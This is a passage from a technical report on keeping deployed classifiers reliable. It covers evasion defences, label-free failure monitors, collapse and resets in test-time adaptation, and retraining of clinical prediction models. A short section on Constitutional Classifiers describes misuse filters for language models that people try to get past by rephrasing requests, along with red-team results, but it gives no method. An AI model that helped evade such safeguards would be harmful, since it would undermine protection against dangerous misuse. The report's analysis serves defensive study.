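| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

The hidden model caught all four attacks, and the system needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the inputs. The uncertainty monitor, which flags inputs on which a group of models disagree, caught none. That failure follows from the test's design, because the simulated attacker discarded any input on which its own similar group of models disagreed.

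The last column weakens the claim that a classifier using every feature can't recover. That classifier did recover once it had labels, and it had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets. In these simulations, using every feature made detection harder but did not make recovery impossible. The table leaves out the half-informed classifier's disadvantage, which is how much easier it was to fool.

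The argument for the conflict therefore rests on a toy example, with partial support from simulation. Joint training might not remove the conflict, because the method works by withholding information from the model that answers. The method's protection also depends on keeping some features secret, but an attacker who copies a whole legitimate input matches the hidden features without knowing which ones they are. Dividing the features again during repair usually gave better accuracy, but it moves some hidden features into the public model. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker who persists through several repairs could learn all the hidden features.

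### What the defences cost

Even if an ideal design exists, a hospital may not be able to afford it. The hospital can then choose only among designs with $C(g) \le B$, where $C(g)$ is the cost of design $g$ over its lifetime and $B$ is the budget. Moskalenko and colleagues call the search for a good balance between cost and protection "affordable resilience".

Compatible defences can still compete for limited computing power. A device that can run its network three times per photograph can use those runs for three voting copies, which protect against faults, but it then has none left for randomised smoothing, which may need 1,000. Some defences also overlap. Moskalenko and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns compact, well-separated classes to help it adapt. This separation can also absorb small attacks, so they argue that defensive distillation, which trains a second network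 on the answers of the first, would add computation without further benefit.

Retraining has a price as well, mostly in labels and testing. Suppose the clinic classifies $n$ photographs per period, each error does as much harm as $c$ unnecessary reviews, and the next change will arrive after $T$ periods. If retraining lowers the error rate by $\Delta$ and costs as much as $K$ reviews, it is worthwhile when

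$$n\,c\,T\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta] > K$$

The expected gain matters because retraining can also lower accuracy. Say accuracy has slipped from 90% to 87%, with $n = 1{,}000$, $c = 10$ and $K = 2{,}500$. If retraining were certain to restore the three points, it would prevent harm equivalent to 300 reviews per period and offset $K$ in the ninth period. If it has a 70% chance of gaining three points and a 30% chance of losing one, the expected gain is 1.8 points, and offsetting $K$ takes 14 periods. If a new change is due after ten periods, the clinic should retrain in the first case but not the second.

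Label delay further weakens the case. If the diagnoses take three periods to arrive, the new version can provide a benefit in only seven of the ten periods. Even if the gain is certain, it is then worth only 2,100 reviews, less than the 2,500 the new version requires.

The clinic could also test the new version before release and discard it if it turned out worse. Over 20 periods, that would avoid an expected 600 reviews' worth of harm. But telling a gain of three points from a loss of one takes about 700 labelled photographs, if the clinic accepts a 5% chance of error either way. At one review per label, the effort of testing outweighs the harm avoided. If each error did as much harm as 100 reviews, the same test would avoid about 6,000 reviews' worth of harm and would clearly be worth doing.

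## Can a classifier detect its own failure without labels, and does adapting then help?

A clinic that retrains its classifier once a year can test each new version on 700 labelled photographs. If the classifier instead adapts to every batch, the labels needed to test each new version arrive late or never. The case for self-repair therefore depends on whether software can detect and correct failures using the classifier's own outputs. If those outputs are misleading, both detection and correction can fail.

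### An alarm that compares two limits

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built a monitor for classifiers that change in use. It tracks the running risk, which in the simplest case is the average error rate since deployment:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the version of the classifier in use at step $k$, and $R_k$ is its error rate on the data of that step. If labels were available, the monitor would work like this:

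1. It calculates an upper limit $U$ for the original classifier's error rate. If that classifier got 100 of 1,000 labelled photographs wrong, the true rate might be as high as 12%. The chance that $U$ is too low is at most $\alpha_{\text{source}}$.
2. After each batch, it calculates a lower limit $L_t$ for the running risk. The chance that $L_t$ is ever too high is at most $\alpha_{\text{test}}$.
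3. It raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the loss of performance that the clinic will tolerate. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm goes off once the lower limit passes 17%.

The word "ever" in the second step matters. An ordinary 95% confidence limit is wrong 5% of the time, so 100 independent checks would almost certainly produce a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues use a time-uniform limit, which is wide enough to hold at every step at once. A false alarm can then happen only if one of the two limits is wrong, so

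$$P(\text{any false alarm}) \le \alpha_{\text{test}} + \alpha_{\text{source}}$$

This total was set to 20% in the experiments, which allows up to one deployment in five to have a false alarm at some point.

Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to react to late failures. Suppose the clinic's error rate jumps from 10% to 40% when the new camera arrives. Even if the monitor had the true label for every example, the running risk would take seven batches to pass 17% if the camera arrived after batch 20, and 61 batches if it arrived after batch 200.

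### Replacing labels with uncertainty

Since the labels are missing, the monitor counts uncertain predictions instead. It flags a photograph when one minus the highest class score exceeds a threshold. The error rate is then

$$\text{error} = \text{flagged} - \text{flagged but right} + \text{unflagged but wrong}$$

In the earlier clinic example, the classifier's confidence was below 80% on 15% of photographs. Of all photographs, 9.6% had confidence below 80% but were classified correctly, and 4.6% had higher confidence but were classified wrongly. The formula gives 15 − 9.6 + 4.6 = 10%, which matches the actual error rate.

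In use, the monitor can measure only the first term. It therefore keeps the original 9.6% for the second term and drops the third. The result is a valid lower limit under one assumption:

$$\overline{\text{flagged but right}} \;\le\; (\text{flagged but right})_{\text{original}} + \overline{\text{unflagged but wrong}}$$

The bars indicate averages over the deployment. The table shows what the monitor would report in three new situations, ignoring sampling error.

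| Situation | Flagged | Flagged but right | Unflagged but wrong | True error | Monitor's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 10% | 5.4% | No alarm |
| Uncertain and often wrong | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 30.4% | Correct alarm |
| Uncertain but mostly right | 40% | 32% | 4% | 12% | 30.4% | False alarm |
| Confident and often wrong | 15% | 9% | 34% | 40% | 5.4% | Missed failure |

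The assumption fails only in the third situation, where the classifier has become less confident but not much less accurate. The monitor counts the drop in confidence as a rise in error, so the promised limit on false alarms no longer applies. The clinic might then take a working classifier out of service.

The fourth situation is more dangerous, and the assumption holds there. The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. Concept drift, such as a revision of the diagnostic criteria, would cause missed failures.

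### What the monitor caught

Adaptation changes the confidence scores. Tent, for example, makes predictions more certain even when accuracy doesn't improve. At every step, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the current version of the model on 1,000 stored labelled images from the original conditions and choose a new threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, so the monitor needs no new labels. Using 100 stored images instead of 1,000 made little difference.

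The researchers first added increasingly strong noise to ImageNet photographs. Tent delayed but didn't prevent an unacceptable error rate. The monitor detected the failure only slightly later than a version with access to the true labels. Averaging the uncertainty scores, without the correction for right answers that had been flagged, missed the failure in three of the four set-ups.

They then tried four adaptation methods on four streams. With the strongest noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every method. It also went off on yearbook portraits taken later than the training data. It correctly stayed off for ordinary ImageNet photographs and for satellite images, where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance.

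To test whether the monitor detects collapse, they ran Tent with a learning rate of 0.1, high enough to make it fail. After a few steps the classifier put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. It probably succeeded because a collapsed classifier gets nearly all of the stored images wrong, so the best threshold flags almost everything. If so, a much simpler check, measuring accuracy on the stored images, would also have caught the collapse.

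The monitor missed severe shifts when used with methods that adapt only the last layer, because their confidence scores varied too little between images to separate right answers from wrong ones. Measuring an image's distance from the nearest class prototype worked better. Developers therefore have to match the measure to the adaptation method. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from the new conditions.

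An alarm also does not determine what to do next. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats it as a reason to stop using the model and begin retraining. If the model is instead meant to repair itself while in use, adaptation has to keep working over long periods.

### Collapse over millions of images

Short tests can make an unstable method look safe. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet photographs in which one type of image corruption gradually changes into another. The streams have three difficulty levels, and the table shows average accuracy with a ResNet-50.

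| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Periodic resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the weights near their original values. On an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, it had scored 43.8% and shown no sign of failing. Press and colleagues use "collapse" more broadly than this report does, to describe any method that scores below the frozen classifier. By their definition, seven published methods collapsed, including some with built-in safeguards. EATA did not collapse with this network, but with a transformer it scored 38.5%, below the frozen classifier's 42.0%.

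Such failures can go unnoticed. A classifier that labels every lesion a mole with full confidence perfectly satisfies Tent's objective. The software reports no error, and a confidence threshold would reject nothing.

The last row of the table is the researchers' own baseline, RDumb. It adapts much as ETA does but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, so errors have limited time to build up. This simple method beat every other method they tested.

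Recalculating the normalisation statistics (second row) does not accumulate mistaken updates, and it beat the frozen classifier at every level without any resets.

Periodic resets discard useful adjustments along with harmful ones. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy immediately after each reset and points out that one reset interval is unlikely to suit every data stream.

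### Choosing when and what to reset

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when collapse seems likely, and usually only part of the network. Their method watches how concentrated the predictions are:

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c$$

The software computes $\hat p_c$ by averaging the raw outputs over a batch and then applying softmax. $C_t$ is the negative of the entropy of $\hat p_c$, so it rises towards zero as one class's share approaches 100%. At the clinic, shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give −0.80, while 97%, 2% and 1% give −0.15.

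The software compares $C_t$ with its own running average, $\bar C_{t-1}$. When $C_t$ is higher, it resets a share of the layers:

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1})$$

Here $r_0$ is the minimum share of layers to reset, and $\lambda_r$ sets how fast that share grows with the warning signal. The reset starts at the output end, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. With 15 layers and a share of one half, it restores the last eight. Another training term pulls the most important weights back towards values that worked earlier in the stream.

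Lim and colleagues tested this on the same kind of long streams. The table includes ROID, an adaptation method that continually mixes the original weights into the current ones.

| Method (ResNet-50) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with periodic resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with selective resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
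| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The paper reports a 44% relative improvement on the hard streams, where accuracy rises from 15.4% to 22.2%. The classifier still gets almost four in five of these images wrong, and a safety-relevant system should reject them instead. On the easy and medium streams, selective resets give accuracy two or three points higher than periodic resets.

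Both the timing of the resets and resetting only part of the network improved accuracy. In a test on one stream per level, the full method averaged 38.3% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when resets came at a fixed interval and 35.4% when every reset covered the whole network.

A skewed batch can look like collapse, because a correct classifier will give mostly one answer if the clinic spends an afternoon on patients with known melanomas. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and improved accuracy in one experiment. A false alarm is therefore much less harmful than in Schirmer and colleagues' system, where it may take the classifier out of service. Hwang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by storing one image for each predicted class and reclassifying the stored set. If most of the set now gets the same answer, today's mix of patients can't be the reason. With images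 of fog arriving one at a time, recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while their method never did.

Other evidence on resets is less consistent. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also triggers resets when there are signs of drift, and reports gains of two to three points over periodic resets on the medium streams. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat resets even when they were timed exactly to each change of conditions. In Lim and colleagues' replication, however, PeTTA scored only 22.6% on the medium streams, far below ETA with periodic resets. The two studies used different streams and paired resets with different adaptation methods, so both results may be correct.

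The same method can give very different results in different tests. On the medium streams, ETA scored 1.1% in Press and colleagues' tests and 19.0% in Lim and colleagues'. On the hard streams, EATA scored 8.7% and 0.8% respectively. A hospital therefore could not assume that its own installation would be as stable as the published one. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that earlier theoretical analyses give no general guarantee for streams that are unlabelled, changing and correlated over time.

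### When the true answers arrive late

Many systems do get labels eventually. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it keeps training on labels that arrive late. On a large stream of photographs to be classified by location, accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived at once and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late. About half of that loss occurred with a delay of only ten steps, or 1,280 photographs. Shortening a long delay slightly may therefore help little.

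Botos and colleagues tested 12 methods that use unlabelled images to compensate for late labels, including test-time adaptation, and gave each the same computing budget. None beat a classifier that trained only on images whose labels had arrived. They attribute this to the computation that unlabelled images require, so the result might differ with a larger budget. Their own method uses the new images only to choose which old labelled ones to train on again, preferring those that look similar. It recovered much of the accuracy lost to the delay, and in some settings all of it.

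Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, examined systems that use the true values for both updates and alarms. These systems forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic 96 steps ahead. This is regression, not classification, so the size of their errors can't be carried over to classifiers. A small add-on corrects a frozen model's forecasts as the true values become known. The researchers tested it on 15 combinations of three forecasting models and five data streams.

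When the add-on received all 96 true values immediately, it beat the frozen model in 12 combinations, but no real system could have those values yet because they are still in the future. When it received each value as it occurred, it lost in 14 of 15 combinations, and the median squared error was 34% higher than the frozen model's. When it waited for the complete set, it lost in all 15, with a median increase of 60%. The add-on's design may be part of the reason, since a different add-on, ORCA, beat the frozen model in all 12 combinations that didn't involve weather data. Still, anyone relying on a test with immediate feedback would have chosen an update rule that made predictions worse in realistic use.

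Separately, the alarm's guarantee required that the order of the errors carry no information, but two consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their true values, so their errors resemble each other. In a simulation with no harmful change, this overlap alone increased the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60. Separate photographs don't overlap in this way, but Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee also assumes independent data, and photographs of the same patient are not independent.

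Adaptation also made lasting changes in the data harder to detect, because the add-on quickly adjusted and its errors looked normal again. Within 960 steps, a detector that tracked the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while one that tracked the add-on's errors raised none. An adaptive classifier should therefore run alongside a frozen copy, used both to detect changes and as a baseline. This requires one extra run of the network per image.

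Han and colleagues also found that the response to an alarm can do damage. One response cleared the add-on's record of how reliable its current settings were, and on the weather data this step alone made the errors grow out of control with two of the three forecasting models. The finding shows that engineers have to test the automatic response as well as the alarm. It doesn't count against the resets described above, because restoring a classifier's original weights is a different operation.

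### Where adaptation has beaten a frozen classifier

Adaptation has helped most where the frozen classifier was weakest. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared frozen and adapted classifiers on CIFAR-10-C under 75 combinations of corruption and severity. At the highest severity, adapting with Tent raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Across all 75 combinations, the average gain was 13.3 points, though recalculating the normalisation statistics accounted for 12.2 of those points. The gain was about 28 points for noise and five for weather effects.

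Each method the study tested did harm in six or seven of the 75 combinations. Most of these involved mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the frozen classifier was already at least 90% accurate. This matters because most deployed classifiers mostly run in ordinary conditions. If adaptation lowers accuracy by one point on ordinary photographs and raises it by 13 points on corrupted ones, it improves overall accuracy only when more than one photograph in 14 is corrupted. The study found no collapse, but its longest stream had only 256 batches.

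Speed can also reverse the result. A car's camera keeps producing images while the software adapts, and the system may have to skip some of them. *Tempora* gives the condition for adaptation to be worthwhile:

$$a_{\text{adapted}} > \frac{a_{\text{frozen}}}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of batches the adapting system processes in time. If the frozen classifier is right on 60% of images and adaptation leaves time for only 80% of batches, the adapted classifier needs more than 75% accuracy on those batches to get more images right overall. The method that won most often without deadlines lost 211 of 240 tests with deadlines.

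The streams in these comparisons also contained no hostile inputs. A classifier that adapts to its inputs can learn from hostile ones, and *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) describes how these can make its predictions worse for ordinary users. A frozen classifier can still misclassify a hostile input, but that input doesn't affect its later predictions.

So far, adaptation has improved results when the images were badly corrupted, the correct labels stayed the same, resets limited the accumulated errors and the software had time to adapt. It has done worse than leaving the classifier unchanged on nearly normal images, on long streams without effective safeguards and under tight deadlines. A better frozen network can also outperform a weaker one that adapts. On Press and colleagues' medium streams, a frozen transformer scored 42.0%, compared with 38.9% for a ResNet-50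 with adaptation and resets. Adapting the transformer with resets raised its score to 50.2%, so the clinic could benefit from both a better network and adaptation.

These results come mainly from artificial corruptions, and no experiment here followed an adaptive classifier through a year of real use. The clinic could run such an experiment as a silent trial. A frozen classifier, one that only recalculates its normalisation statistics, and one that adapts with resets would classify the same photographs in their natural order, and doctors would see only the frozen version's answers. The year should include long ordinary periods, at least one change of camera, and a return to the old camera.

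Comparing two versions takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of each, because photographs on which they agree can't affect the difference. If the frozen and adaptive versions disagree on 80 of 1,000 photographs, the clinic needs only those 80 diagnoses. If the adaptive version is right on 45, the frozen one on 25 and neither on ten, the adaptive version is two percentage points more accurate. To test the alarm on errors that both versions share, the clinic would also need diagnoses for a random sample of the photographs on which they agree.

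Self-repair would pass the test if the adaptive version beat both others over the whole year, stayed above an agreed minimum accuracy, and set off its alarm before biopsies revealed a failure. If the version with recalculated statistics did just as well, the clinic would have no reason to let a classifier learn from its own predictions. If biopsies revealed failures first, the clinic would still need people to check the classifier's answers, however well it adapted.

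## Do updates make deployed classifiers safer, and who may approve them?

Hospitals have used statistical prediction models for many years, and their records show how the models' performance changes over time. Most of these models use facts about a patient to calculate a probability, such as a 30% risk of death. A threshold then turns the probability into a class, such as "high risk". Researchers can run a model through old cases in date order and compare several update schedules on the same patients.

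A model can decline in two ways. Its discrimination gets worse if it less reliably gives higher predicted risks to patients who die than to those who survive. Its calibration gets worse if its probabilities no longer match how often the outcome occurs. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses scores 0.5.

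### How medical models age

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* reports that accuracy has declined in many clinical fields, for simple regression models as well as machine learning. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes the well-known case of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death soon after heart surgery. Patients' outcomes improved so quickly that the model became outdated. The article also cites nine real examples in which a new way of measuring a predictor worsened a model's calibration. Retraining isn't always the right response. If a hospital's records system adopts a new data standard, correcting the resulting technical error may be enough.

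*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports that a model trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 was worse at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients admitted from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of these later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period. The researchers also trained a model on data from 2008 to 2016 and adapted it with 1,500 unlabelled samples from the later years, but it missed about as many cases as a model trained on the older data alone.

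### Retraining in a children's emergency department

The most detailed comparison of schedules comes from Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. They replayed 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. When a child arrived, the model estimated the probability that the hospital would admit them. Adding up the day's probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed. The researchers measured the average daily error of that forecast:

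$$E = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|\sum_i p_{d,i} - a_d\right|$$

Here $p_{d,i}$ is the predicted probability for child $i$ on day $d$, $a_d$ is the number of children admitted that day, and $D$ is the number of days. If three children have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the predicted need is 1.5 beds. If the hospital admits two of them, the error is 0.5.

The first year of data served only for training and validation. The table shows averages over the following five years for seven of the ten schedules.

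| Retraining | AUC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years instead of weekly barely changes the AUC but more than doubles the bed error. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed most of the problem. The error of the model that was never retrained rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, because it increasingly underestimated admissions after 2022. In the first half of 2024 the hospital admitted about 38 children a day. The published averages and spreads imply that a planner who expected 38 every day would have been wrong by about five, so the old model had become less accurate than this constant guess.

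The inputs had changed enough that a separate classifier could tell visits from 2022 to 2024 apart from first-year visits with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The relationship between admission and features such as triage priority had also changed, which is called concept drift. These changes coincided with Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19.

Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly. They found no significant difference between monthly and weekly retraining, although that is weaker evidence than a test designed to show equivalence. More frequent retraining did not always do better. Retraining every three months gave an error of 3.69, slightly worse than every six months, and yearly retraining did slightly worse than retraining every two years (3.94). A likely reason is that a schedule does well if an update happens to fall just after a shift. This favors retraining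 when a monitor detects drift, which the researchers propose as future work, with monthly retraining as a possible minimum.

Retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so computing power would not stop a hospital from retraining. Checking the 60 versions that monthly retraining produces over five years would take far more work. Even the model retrained weekly had an average error of 5.0 beds in the third quarter of 2021, when the number of visits swung widely from day to day. It also identified only 45% of the children who were admitted, so a freshly trained model may be useful for planning beds but still be a poor guide to individual patients.

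### When retraining makes a model worse

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) got a less favourable result with past lung transplant data in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They used 2,853 US transplants from 2007 to 2009 to build a model that predicts the risk of death within a year, then tested ways of updating it on 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, so the old model's risk estimates were generally too high.

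The mildest remedy is recalibration, which leaves the model alone and corrects its output:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the old risk and $p'$ is the corrected one. One version of the method adjusts only the intercept, $a$, and keeps $b$ at 1, while the other adjusts both. To move the average patient from 17.8% to 13.2%, $a$ would be about −0.35, which would lower another patient's risk from 30% to about 23%. Full refitting re-estimates all 15 of the model's parameters.

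The table shows the results of quarterly updates that used only the latest quarter's patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The calibration slope should be 1. A slope near 0 means that differences in predicted risk are almost unrelated to differences in actual risk.

| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
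|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Update only if statistical tests favour it | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 |
| Refit every quarter | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that every form of updating improved the Brier score. But the gain from quarterly refitting was not statistically significant, and the overall score was the same as without updates. Refitting clearly worsened the other two measures. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, or about four deaths per parameter, so the model mostly learned chance patterns. When refitting used seven older quarters of data alongside the newest, it reached an AUC of 0.602 and a slope of 0.761.

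The fourth strategy most closely resembles drift-triggered retraining. Each quarter, a series of tests compared the current model with a recalibrated version and a refitted one. This halved the number of updates, but five of the 12 updates were full refits, which probably caused most of the damage. With two quarters of new data per decision, the same tests led to five updates, and the slope rose to 0.754. A trigger helps only if the system also has enough data to choose the right repair.

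Recalibration also helped only modestly. Giving every patient the same risk of 13.2% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.115. The old model did worse than that, and the recalibrated model did only slightly better.

The replay probably overstates how well every strategy that updates performs, because it ignores label delay. It updates the model with one quarter's patients and tests it on the next quarter's, but doctors don't know whether a patient has survived a year until that year is over. The delay matters much less in Perth, since a hospital soon knows whether it has admitted a child. Perth also had about 1,300 visits a week. The skin clinic is more like the transplant registry, because it has 20 melanomas per 1,000 photographs and waits weeks for biopsies. It should start by recalibrating the classifier's scores and refit the whole network only after collecting much more data.

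### How a model changes its own data

In real use, doctors act on a classifier's predictions, and their actions change the records that later versions learn from. A replay misses this effect because nobody acts on the predictions. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns of the effect for T-MACS, a cardiac risk model used in emergency departments. Using the model changes the mix of patients and the link between the predictors and the outcome, so the model's success can make it less accurate.

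Suppose 30 of 100 patients with certain warning signs would die without treatment. The model estimates their risk at 30%, which is above the alarm threshold of 20%, so an alarm sounds and treatment saves 20 of them. The records now show 10 deaths. A version retrained on these records would estimate the same patients' risk at 10%. The alarm would no longer sound, doctors would treat fewer of these patients, and deaths would rise towards 30 again.

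The skin clinic faces a similar loop. If the classifier labels a melanoma as a mole, the patient goes home without a biopsy and the clinic may record the lesion as a mole. The next version is then trained on the wrong label, and more frequent retraining would spread the error faster. To break the loop, the clinic could send a random sample of lesions classified as moles to a dermatologist or exclude unconfirmed diagnoses from training. In the first example, the developers would have to account for the treatment each patient received.

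### Switching off and replacing models

Sometimes the safest response to a change is to stop using the model. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early-warning system. Nurses had reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, which counted alerts before and during the pandemic, offers two explanations. The model may have been less accurate for the new patients, or its alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for staff to handle. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so even an accurate model would have raised many alerts.

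Retraining would address only the first cause. The second is a shortage of people to respond, as in the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars all sent requests for help at once. A pause stops useful alerts along with false ones. The pause may have done little harm here because, according to the study, no sepsis warning system had been reliably shown to improve patients' outcomes.

The developers of QRISK, which predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke, make planned updates every year with recent data. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes how they also added predictors when they revised QRISK2 to produce QRISK3. People choose and check each change. Hospital models that monitor and update themselves are at an earlier stage. One such system, in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, estimates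 the survival of hospitalised COVID-19 patients.

### Misuse classifiers and opponents who adapt

People who want dangerous help from a language model change their requests to get past a classifier, which patients don't do with their symptoms. Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that look for such misuse, and it has published figures for two generations of these classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Building them on a smaller Claude model had already reduced the added computation. In automated tests, the system also caught types of attack that its developers had kept out of training.

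The next generation, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses two stages. The usual reason for such a design is cost. If a cheap first stage costs $c_1$ per request and passes a share $q$ of requests to a second stage that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In a hypothetical example where $c_1$ is 1% of the main model's computation, $c_2$ is 20% and $q$ is 5%, the total is 2%, compared with 20% if the larger classifier checked everything. In the published system, the second stage includes a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a probe reads a model's internal activations. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and an overhead of 3.5%. Testers found no general method that got answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

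The refusal figures (0.38% before the update and 0.05% after) and the overhead figures (23.7% before and 3.5% after) can't be compared directly because they were measured differently. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, counted per conversation, while the 0.05% is the total share of queries refused. If a conversation contains eight queries and each has a 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations will include a refusal. The 23.7% overhead is relative to the unguarded model, but the 3.5% is relative to the last-generation system. If that means the new system adds 3.5% as much computation as a predecessor that added 23.7%, its overhead is less than 1%. The new version may well be better on every count, as its developers report, but readers can't calculate the size of the improvement from these numbers.

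A developer also can't tell from a refusal rate how many refusals were mistakes. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million queries. If only 50 of the million queries were dangerous, at least 450 refusals were wrong. All 500 could be right if 1,000 queries were dangerous, but then the classifier would have let the other 500 through. The developer would need people to label a sample of both refused and answered queries to distinguish these cases.

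### Missing failures and missing trials

The misuse filter's second kind of error leaves no trace unless someone notices the harm. Medicine has the same problem when a patient with a missed melanoma goes to another hospital. Published failures are those that somebody noticed, traced to the model and decided to write up, so they are probably only some of the total. The Michigan pause became known because researchers studied it. The literature may omit hospitals that quietly turn off a bad model, as well as hospitals whose model works well for ten years without an update, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the published cases.

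Replaying the same patients' data through updated and unchanged models makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out how doctors react to the models. A before-and-after comparison includes those reactions, but other things change at the same time, as they did at Michigan, where the patients, the workload and the disease all changed within weeks.

A randomised trial would deal with both problems. Health authorities could assign 40 hospitals at random either to receive monthly updates or to keep the approved version for a year, then compare missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatments. They would need to randomise hospitals rather than patients, because an update affects how staff treat everyone. They would also need a rule for stopping early if one group did much worse. Williams and colleagues present their replay as grounds for clinical testing of models that forecast bed use. Those models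 would be a good place to start, since a wrong forecast of beds does less direct harm than a wrong diagnosis.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Regulators have had to write rules without such trials. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category it defines mainly by use. The requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are in *Article 15* (European Commission). These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

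Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through backup and fail-safe plans, among other means. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as poisoned training data and altered inputs.

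If a classifier continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, and deal with any that remain. This provision addresses problems like the cardiac and skin-clinic examples above. It does not directly cover collapse, which can happen even if the classifier's answers have no effect on its next inputs, so the general requirement of consistent performance would have to cover that.

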